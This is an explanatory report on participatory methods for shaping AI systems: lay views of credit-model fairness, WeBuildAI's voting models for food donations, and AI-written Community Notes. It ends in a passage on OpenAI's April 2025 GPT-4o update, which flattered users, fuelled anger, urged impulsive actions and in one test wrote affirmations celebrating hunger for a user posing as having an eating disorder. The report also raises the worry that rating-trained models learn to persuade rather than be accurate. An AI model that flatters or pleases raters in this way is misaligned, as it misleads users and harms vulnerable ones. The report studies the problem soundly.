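Luo and colleagues asked potential loan applicants without AI expertise which features a credit model should treat fairly, how to measure this, and how much unfairness they would accept. The main analysis covers 26 people, who could choose from eight existing measures or describe their own. None of their 128 choices was demographic parity, the measure behind the ratio in both loan projects. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires a decision to stay the same if one feature changes and everything else about the applicant does not. They described their own measures 28 times and chose equal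 opportunity 20 times.

Most participants used different measures for different features. They also looked beyond gender and age. For example, 15 wanted to check that the model did not discriminate by whether applicants had given a telephone number. For the most common combinations of a feature and an existing measure, they would accept gaps of about 3–6% on average, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow, so strictness was not their objection to demographic parity.

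The choice of fairness measure matters a great deal when there are proxies. In the example with working hours, changing an applicant's gender has no effect on the retrained model's decision, so the model passes the counterfactual test, but its parity ratio is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A user who removed gender from that model would have done what many of Luo and colleagues' participants asked for, but the result would still be severely unfair by the parity ratio.

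The user in this example may not know that working hours can act as a proxy for gender, and may be unhappy to learn that the model refuses 80% of women. A measure such as the parity ratio is useful because it shows this consequence, whatever the user intended. Nakao and colleagues also mention the objections that lay users can be biased and that fairness is a human right which should apply to everyone consistently. They reply that users should contribute to decisions about fairness but not make them alone.

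A lender therefore needs to check separately whether a change did what the person wanted and whether the resulting model is acceptable. To check the change, the lender needs people to say what they want before anyone scores their feedback, because a mark of "unfair" could mean that the person objects to the role of gender, thinks the applicant could afford the loan, or believes the prediction is wrong. Anti-discrimination law is relevant to whether the model is acceptable, and the lender can apply it to the pooled model without excluding anyone for an unpopular view of fairness.

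Lay users can state their aims precisely if they get enough help. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people turned their own ideas of fairness into criteria that a program could test. One participant's criterion was how often the model correctly classified foreign workers who had good credit despite late past payments. Participants could also use the tool to set rules for the decision process, for example that gender must not contribute or that credit history must count for more than foreign-worker status. Each session took about 95 minutes, and researchers helped participants express ideas that the tool did not support.

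Study 2 collected some of the information needed for a fairer test of feedback. Before they started, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which Taka and colleagues interpret as counterfactual fairness. The researchers then measured counterfactual fairness in every participant's personal model and found small average improvements for age and marital status and a slight decline for gender. They did not report whether the models of those 31 participants came closer to this kind of fairness than the other participants' models.

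## 412 Food Rescue: models of the participants vote on their behalf

In the loan projects, researchers merged people's feedback before the model made its decisions. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that gives each participant a separate model of their preferences. For every new case, these models rank the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

Lee and colleagues developed the method with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that passes on surplus food. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, it calls 412 Food Rescue, where a dispatcher decides which food pantry, shelter or other organisation should get it. A volunteer then drives the food there. On a busy day, one dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often made the most convenient choice. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

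Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. The staff did not know how to balance these aims, so Lee and colleagues asked three employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). The people who eat the food did not take part because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on the recipient organisations' staff to represent their interests.

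### Building a model of one person

In earlier interviews, people from these groups said what should count in a fair decision. The researchers kept the factors mentioned most often for which they had reliable data. These were travel time, the organisation's size, the type of food, how recently and how often the organisation had received donations, and poverty, income and access to fresh food in its neighbourhood.

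Over several sessions, each participant then went through these steps:

1. **Comparing pairs.** A website showed two made-up organisations, and the participant chose which should get the donation. Everyone did this 40 to 50 times, and a program fitted a model to the answers.
2. **Writing rules.** The participant gave points to each factor, for instance more points for a shorter drive, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to update their fitted model.
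3. **Checking both models.** The researchers showed how each model awarded points, without saying which was which. They went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers to 50 new pairs. The participant then chose the model that should vote.

The fitted model is a weighted sum, like the loan model at the start. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of WeBuildAI's developers, sets out the mathematics. An organisation with features **x** has the score **β** · **x**, where **β** is the list of the person's weights. The person's impression of an organisation varies randomly around its score, following a normal distribution with variance 1/2. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is therefore

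Φ(**β** · **a** − **β** · **b**),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 84%.

Across 14 people, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of the answers to the 50 new pairs, compared with 78% for the rules and 50% for guessing. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. Of the 15 people who compared their two models, ten chose the fitted one and five chose their rules. The comparison slightly favoured the fitted models, because many people had updated their fitted models after writing the rules.

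One manager of a shelter and food pantry chose rules that predicted 76% of the manager's answers over a fitted model that predicted 90%, because the manager believed policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. The method of asking also affected the answers. Comparing pairs made one employee think of daily operations and favour short drives, but the employee's rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. The employee kept the fitted model because it was more practical.

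Eight people dropped out before they could check their models. The researchers still included those models in the final vote.

### Combining the rankings with the Borda count

When a donation comes in, every model scores all the organisations that could take it and ranks them. The Borda count turns each ranking into points. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points, so with four options the first gets 3 points and the last gets 0. The option with the most points overall wins.

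Suppose four organisations could take a donation, and each is marked out of 10 for closeness, need and time since its last donation. The staff model scores each organisation as 2 × closeness + time, the recipient model as 2 × need + time, and the volunteer model as the sum of all three marks.

| | Closeness | Need | Time | Staff score | Recipient score | Volunteer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
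| Ash | 9 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 11 | 17 |
| Birch | 6 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Cedar | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| Dale | 10 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 13 |

The next table converts these scores into Borda points. In the last column, the three models have 46, 24 and 19 votes instead of one each.

| | Staff | Recipient | Volunteer | Total, equal votes | Total, unequal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | **181** |
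| Birch | 1 | 2 | 3 | **6** | 151 |
| Cedar | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 110 |
| Dale | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 92 |

With equal votes, Birch wins. Each model ranks a different option first, so counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie. Ash, which the staff model ranks first, wins when the votes are unequal.

The Borda count uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying all of a model's weights by ten would not change its ranking, so people cannot gain influence by exaggerating, as they can when a system averages weights. But the count also ignores how strong a preference is. The volunteer model's scores for Birch and Cedar differ by one point and the recipient model's differ by six, yet both differences count equally.

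People could still choose weights that favour their own interests. Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to benefit from this, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee. That may be too optimistic for recipient organisations. A pantry in a very poor neighbourhood knows that a high weight on poverty will help it in almost every decision, although its model is only one of 23.

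### Who gets how many votes

The unequal votes in the example come from the project. In a workshop and interviews, Lee and colleagues asked participants how much influence each group should have, and averaged the answers. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
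| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Most participants gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the operation and know all of it. Nearly all, including the donors, put donors last or joint last because donors have no further role once the food leaves the building.

If each model had one vote, the staff would have had 13% of the votes instead of 46%. This matters because the staff's models tended to weight travel time and the last donation much more than anything else, while the other groups' models spread their weight more evenly. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the unequal votes changed the winner.

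### Results on past donations

To test the combined system, Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = all to one) | 68 | 42 |
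| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system would have spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. Choosing organisations at random would have spread it more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

The simulation was easier than a dispatcher's job. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not accept the type of food, but a real organisation may also fail to answer the phone or have no room that day. The test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the vote. Any program that considers every organisation and favours those that have waited longest would probably spread donations more evenly than a dispatcher in a hurry. A comparison with a simple rule written by the staff would have helped to separate this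 effect from that of the vote.

### What participants thought of it

All participants said that the organisation's openness to different groups and its concern for fairness made them trust the system and the organisation more. Eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more positively, some because they now knew how hard the decisions were. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied widely.

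One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing the other models. This person cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and saw that the staff's models gave these little weight. The volunteer still considered the system fair, but wondered whether everyone had put enough effort into their models.

These opinions come from interviews with people who had volunteered for the project, and the study had no comparison group. One donor trusted the system partly because they had gotten to know the researchers, which would not happen in a larger rollout.

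Nearly everyone was glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision. The program only listed the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with their Borda points and each group's average ranking. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies.

### The tool that went into use

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into operation next, but the voting models do not seem to have gone into regular use. Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents the results on past donations. Dispatchers now have a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use. It grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, WeBuildAI's first author, and became widely available in 2024. The software removes organisations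 that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest without votes from personal models, favouring those that are nearby or have not received anything for a while.

Although all the participants' models had favoured poorer neighbourhoods, the list also leaves out neighbourhood need, because data on food insecurity are patchy across the areas the software covers. The two factors the tool uses, distance and time since the last donation, mattered most in the staff's models.

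In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports for Food Rescue Hero that the number of donations going to the quarter of organisations that had received the fewest has doubled since the feature was introduced. This fits the simulation, but there is no comparison group, and organisations with unusually few donations would tend to receive more later even without the feature.

Another food-matching platform, deployed in April 2024, also does not use votes. Its developers used theory and experiments to choose one algorithm, which assigns each load to a food bank (*Automating Food Drop*, 2024). Research on voting models has continued elsewhere. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six language models on volunteers' choices between policy proposals to explore whether such models could act as people's software agents.

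### Who chooses the options?

A person who compares two food pantries cannot answer that both need a refrigerator more than another delivery. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object that collecting preferences leaves the options unquestioned. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked schools and an algorithm tried to give them their highest choices. Some Black parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods so that their children would not have to travel, but they could not ask for this by ranking existing schools. Schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

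The best reply is that some decisions are choices among existing options. Food that expires today has to go to an organisation that is open today, and someone will choose one whether or not there is a vote. WeBuildAI also let people influence how the system judges the options. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite it as an example of this, and accept that pooling preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources. But the researchers chose the final factors, and the people who depended on the food could not propose any. The reply therefore justifies voting on where today's donation goes, but not leaving every decision about food aid to such votes.

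*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) found that most projects offer people even less. The study examined 80 papers on self-described participatory AI projects. All 80 projects involved people in designing the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or goal. Only eight involved them in deciding what the system was for, and none let them reject the use of AI. Delgado and colleagues conclude that most projects consult people on details and leave the main decisions to the developers.

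One practical defence comes from an interviewee who had worked on a resource allocation system and told Delgado and colleagues that "you can't have people constantly voting like 100 times a day". Delgado and colleagues accept that not every project needs to aim for full control by participants, but they warn that token participation can be worse than none. WeBuildAI involved its participants more than most projects do, since they shaped the models and set the groups' shares of the vote. However, its researchers chose the Borda count, and 412 Food Rescue had already decided that it wanted an algorithm.

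### Models that keep voting after people change their minds

A model can keep voting for years after the person it represents last answered a question. Delgado and colleagues call such a model a "snapshot" of someone's values and warn that it can become outdated. The interviewee quoted above had seen people's priorities change even while they were building their models. Some first thought about their own access to resources, then started to consider poverty.

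Two studies have measured how stable such answers are, using choices between two patients who need the same kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people some of the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, people almost never did so when one patient's claim was obviously stronger.

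In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found changes of 6–20%, with more changes on pairs that involved more trade-offs. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models differed more when the sessions were further apart. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, predictions became less accurate over time.

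If the participants in Pittsburgh wavered as much, some of the 17% of answers their fitted models mispredicted would reflect their own inconsistency rather than a fault in the models. Such random errors do limited damage to a Borda count. Procaccia describes a theorem that assumes each model's ranking is a noisy version of the person's true ranking, with larger errors less likely. Under that assumption, if the true rankings would put one option clearly ahead of another, the noisy rankings are unlikely to reverse their order.

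But the theorem assumes that each model errs independently. Even if they do, the project's unequal vote shares mean that errors in the 23 models cancel out only about as well as they would among 12 models with equal votes. Averaging also does not remove errors that the models share, just as it does not remove mistakes that workers shared in FIND. If the whole staff came to care more about poverty, their models would all be outdated in the same way and would still have 46% of the votes.

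One remedy is to ask people again from time to time, and Lee and colleagues considered letting participants update their models whenever they liked. Designers would then have to decide which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. They argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention. People's choices alone do not show which of these caused a change, so the system would also have to ask for their reasons.

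## Community Notes: volunteers rate notes written by AI

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, can add a short note with a link to a source under a misleading post. When it began in 2021, only volunteers wrote the notes, but since September 2025 AI programs have proposed them too. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to all users only if the ratings are good enough. Unlike in WeBuildAI, where models voted on people's behalf, the volunteers cast every vote themselves, including on notes written by AI.

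The volunteers judge the AI's text and sources. They can give reasons for a rating, for example that a note contains speculation or that the post did not need a note. They cannot see what led the AI to write the note, and they cannot edit any weights or conditions. Their ratings affect the AI only through rules and training that other people designed.

### Why approval from one side is not enough

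If X showed the notes with the best average ratings, the political camp with more raters could decide which notes appear. Community Notes therefore uses bridging, which favours notes approved by people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the core of the method. The scoring program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

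μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how much more or less generous this person is than other raters.
- f_u is the person's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product raises the predicted rating if the viewpoints match and lowers it if they clash.
- i_n is how helpful people find the note after the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint. It serves as the note's helpfulness score.

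The program searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar values of f_u. This method, matrix factorisation, approximates a huge table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each person and each note. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that f_u closely follows political ideology in practice, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right, even though raters never tell the program their politics.

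Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X shows a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. A few other conditions apply.

Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, all either "helpful" or "not helpful". μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and f_u is −1 for people on the left and 1 for people on the right.

| | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Average rating | i_n | f_n |
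|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

To reproduce the ratings of note A, the formula has to give 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2 × i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.30 and f_n is −0.50. For note B, both lines equal 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.60. X would show only note B.

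In this example, i_n depends on the mean of the two sides' average ratings, so having four times as many raters on the left as on the right does not raise note A's i_n. With 50 raters from each side, the note's average rating would have been 0.50, but its i_n would still have been 0.30.

Bridging corrects for mistakes that only one side makes, so it doesn't help when both sides make the same mistake, as FIND's workers sometimes did. It also treats an accurate note that one side rejects the same as a slanted one.

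### Why a good note can fail for lack of ratings

The full calculation adds a penalty for large values, which is five times as heavy for i_n as for f_n. Laprevotte works out that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is the score that the ratings alone would support and k is the number of ratings, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97).

With 100 ratings, this lowers note B's score from 0.60 to 0.55, and X still shows the note. With ten ratings in the same proportions, the score would be 0.32, and X would not show the note. Note B needs at least 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

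The penalty stops a few enthusiastic early raters from getting a note shown, but it also makes a note's outcome depend on how many volunteers rate it. Notes that have neither passed nor failed stay in the category "Needs More Ratings".

### How ratings reach the AI writers

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the programme admits and controls AI writers. They run both the system they evaluate and its largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

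Anyone can connect an AI writer, but its notes reach volunteers only after it passes an admission test on its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. A small text classifier also estimates whether raters would say the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. It was trained on past ratings and the reasons people gave for them, so earlier volunteers influence which AI writers today's volunteers see. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

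After an AI writer is admitted, the number of notes it can write each day depends on its "hit rate". This is the number of its recent notes that X showed minus the number that raters rejected, divided by the total number of its recent notes.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Suppose X has shown 15 of a writer's last 100 notes and raters have rejected three. The hit rate is 12%, so the writer may propose 110 notes a day. If raters reject two more of the undecided notes, the hit rate falls to 10% and the quota to 50. If they reject eight of the last ten notes they reached a verdict on, the writer may propose only two a day.

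These demands are stricter than they look. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% of those by human writers are shown and 9.0% are rejected. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and a quota of five notes a day.

Past ratings also determine which posts an AI writer can fetch. Every writer can use a list of about 430 posts a day for which several users have requested a note. The largest list has over 24,000 posts a day, including posts that a single user has questioned, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether they are true. To use it, a writer must have had at least 100 more notes shown than rejected over the past 90 days.

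The Community Writer deletes its own notes when they seem unlikely to qualify, sometimes after only three ratings. Every minute, it counts the new ratings from the left, the centre and the right, and a statistical model estimates whether the note will ever qualify. Deleted notes still count against the program's quota, so it cannot propose notes carelessly and delete the failures without penalty.

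These measures change how many of the language model's notes people see, but they don't change the model itself. The Community Writer also puts recent verdicts into a prompt. Before the program submits a note, a model compares it with 100 recent notes that X showed and 100 that raters rejected or the program deleted. This can stop the program from repeating a mistake without retraining.

The Community Writer writes notes with the standard Grok 4.20 and with CN Grok, a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. Only CN Grok learns directly from the volunteers. Li and colleagues had proposed such training a year earlier under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". In their proposal, a model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. A program then combines the predictions into an expected i_n, which is used as the reward signal.

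Suppose raters on the left would give one draft 0.9 on average and raters on the right would give it 0.3, while both groups would give another draft 0.7. If 80% of raters are on the left, the first draft has the higher average rating, 0.78 compared with 0.70. But with μ at 0.2 as before, its expected i_n is lower, 0.40 compared with 0.50. Training the model on i_n instead of average ratings would therefore push it towards the second draft rather than the first.

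Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok's training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they do not say whether it follows this recipe. They also do not compare CN Grok's results with those of the standard Grok, so their figures cannot show how much the training contributed.

### Half of the notes that X shows

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X showed, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. Part of this efficiency comes from deleting notes early, and Miller and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted notes would have recovered.

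Miller and colleagues present the AI notes as an addition to human work. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers joined. Of the posts with a shown note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's note and saw no need to write another. But some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer, and others might have if the AI had not been faster.

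### AI and human notes on the same posts

As a test from outside the company, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

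X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but the human notes had a better chance of gathering ratings. People can write a note as soon as they see a misleading post, while the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 51 ratings needs an r of 0.47 to qualify, while one with 22 needs 0.56.

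Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was almost as large on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. That near-zero gap matters because bridging requires approval from both sides, although Li and Bakker describe the result as an advantage across the political spectrum.

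The researchers then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, but the proportions of AI and human notes that would have qualified did not differ significantly. This comparison is still imperfect, because someone who reads two notes may judge the second in light of the first. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 16% of cases and the human note in 13%.

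*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, reports a much larger advantage for AI. It analyses 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Shown, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per shown note | 304 | 908 |

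The AI and human writers in this comparison were not working on the same posts. AI writers get theirs from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people also write about cryptocurrency spam and add notes to posts that they do not consider misleading. This difference seems to matter a great deal. In Li and Bakker's data, 18.0% of human notes succeeded on the posts their AI had chosen, about twice the rate that R Street found for human notes in general. The admission test and quotas also keep many weak AI notes out of the comparison.

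Both studies found that raters were more likely to say an AI note was unnecessary. In one of R Street's examples, an AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

### Notes that Grok revises after suggestions

A rating of "not helpful" does not show an AI how to improve a note. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when an experienced note writer flags a post. Volunteers rate the draft and can also suggest changes in their own words, and Grok decides whether to write a new version.

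*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 note versions up to early May, covering 10,600 posts. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by type and Grok to judge whether the next version adopted them. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context.

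Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording or format. It adopted only 4% of objections to the use of AI and 1% of personal value judgements. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

The suggestions that Grok adopted most often were not always the most helpful. Across 285 revisions, those that incorporated a challenge to a claim raised i_n by an estimated 0.085 more than other revisions, while criticism of sources had no clear effect. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller gains.

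De and colleagues also found that the last version of a note usually scored higher than the first, and the best version higher still. The best version's score overstates the improvement, because the highest of several uncertain scores will tend to beat the first even if the text does not improve. Notes that started with low scores gained the most. Chance variation would produce the same pattern, but those notes also had more room to improve.

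Only 1.8% of collaborative notes qualified to be shown, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all versions of a note, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. With five ratings, Laprevotte's formula requires an r of 1.12. Five "helpful" ratings are not enough to reach that unless they come from unusually harsh raters.

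Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse, because each new version counts as a new note and starts with none. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the old ratings and using the ratings of people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

The comparison is not entirely fair to collaborative notes. About three-quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so they may have been harder to correct or less visible. The volunteers who took part had also rated more notes than people who rated other notes (an average of 936 each, compared with 252), and their viewpoints were more polarised.

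### Agreement is not accuracy

Before AI writers joined Community Notes, Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to please raters might learn to write convincing notes instead of accurate ones. The risk exists for any model whose reward signal comes from ordinary users' ratings, including chat models.

The evidence since then is incomplete because none of the four evaluations had independent experts check whether the notes were true. In Li and Bakker's test, raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, and AI notes cited sources that an independent rating service considered more reliable. But raters will not mark a false note as incorrect if it has convinced them, and a reliable source may not support the note that cites it.

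Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The fact-checkers saw a use for AI in drafting and summarising notes, but worried about invented sources and missing local context. Many wanted people to check AI notes before publication. Community Notes already requires this, although its raters need no expertise in the subject.

Bridging can also keep accurate notes hidden. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none qualified to be shown. DiResta, who runs an AI note writer, concludes that even well-supported corrections often fail to appear on highly partisan topics.

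In October 2026 NewsGuard found that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). AI writers may help a little. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though the difference in posts also affects this comparison. A lower threshold would let through more of the accurate notes, but also more notes that only one side trusts.

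Biased or coordinated raters can distort which notes X shows. The platform's published safeguards include requiring a minimum number of ratings and approval across viewpoints. Raters need a verified phone number and an account more than six months old, and they must rate other people's notes before they can write their own. X holds a note back briefly after it qualifies and keeps recalculating its status for two weeks. The scoring code and the ratings are public, so outsiders can check the results.

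### Fewer writers behind more notes

Li and colleagues also feared that AI notes would all sound alike, because a bland style may be the safest way to satisfy both sides. They suggested rewarding models for originality as well as for high scores. The later studies show that fewer writers account for more of the notes, but they do not measure whether the notes have become more similar.

The online publication Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' statement that the Community Writer uses several accounts.

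X's staff design the scoring rule, the quotas and the Community Writer, the program that writes roughly half of the notes shown. Volunteers can reject any of these notes, but if the program overlooks a subject, another AI writer or a person has to write the missing note.

It is less certain whether people will keep writing notes. R Street found that human writers produced a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, so AI notes did not seem to be driving people away by March 2026. But Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number of active authors had mostly fallen that year. Only 29% of those who started in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. Another Indicator article cites research showing that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though this does not prove that Grok was the cause.

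### Too many notes for the volunteers

The warning about overloaded volunteers has the clearest support. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note in effect needs to be shown. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that met every core condition except the required i_n. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Waiting often does not help, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

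AI writers add to the queue of notes awaiting ratings, but their notes use fewer ratings for each one that succeeds. AI notes also waste some of the volunteers' time. R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers called an AI note unnecessary and estimated that these ratings took about 6,900 hours.

R Street proposes sending volunteers first to notes by writers with a good record. It estimates that if people rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, X could show another 6,193. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that already have a verdict. Miller and colleagues point out that volunteers can skip notes they do not find helpful, so some of these notes may lack ratings because people saw them and skipped them for that reason.

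Laprevotte proposes a rule that makes better use of the existing ratings. It compares a note with notes that X has already shown on eight measures, such as the amount of support and opposition from each side. X would publish the note if the evidence is at least as strong on every measure as it was for several earlier notes, with some extra protection against opposing ratings.

In a replay of 857,256 past notes, the rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had shown and 35,945 that X had not. Raters from a broad sample judged these additional notes about as favourably as the notes that only X's method had selected. A replay cannot show how writers and raters would respond to the new rule, but it suggests that X could show many more notes without asking volunteers for more work.

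R Street also suggests adding AI raters, which would go against Li and colleagues' principle that only people should rate. Several models, trained on past ratings by people with different viewpoints, would make a first assessment that counts for less than a human's. Because these models would vote on new notes based on old ratings, much as the models in Pittsburgh voted on donations, someone would have to check whether the volunteers still agreed with the models' votes.

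## GPT-4o in April 2025: users' ratings help push a model towards flattery

ChatGPT users can give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward signal to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

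ChatGPT users rate answers written for them alone, often about their own plans or feelings, whereas Community Notes volunteers with different views rate the same text, which is meant for the public.

### From release to withdrawal

The fuller of OpenAI's two published accounts of the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

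According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. The earlier of OpenAI's two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports 500 million weekly users, so even rare replies of this kind could have reached many people.

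### How approval can outweigh accuracy

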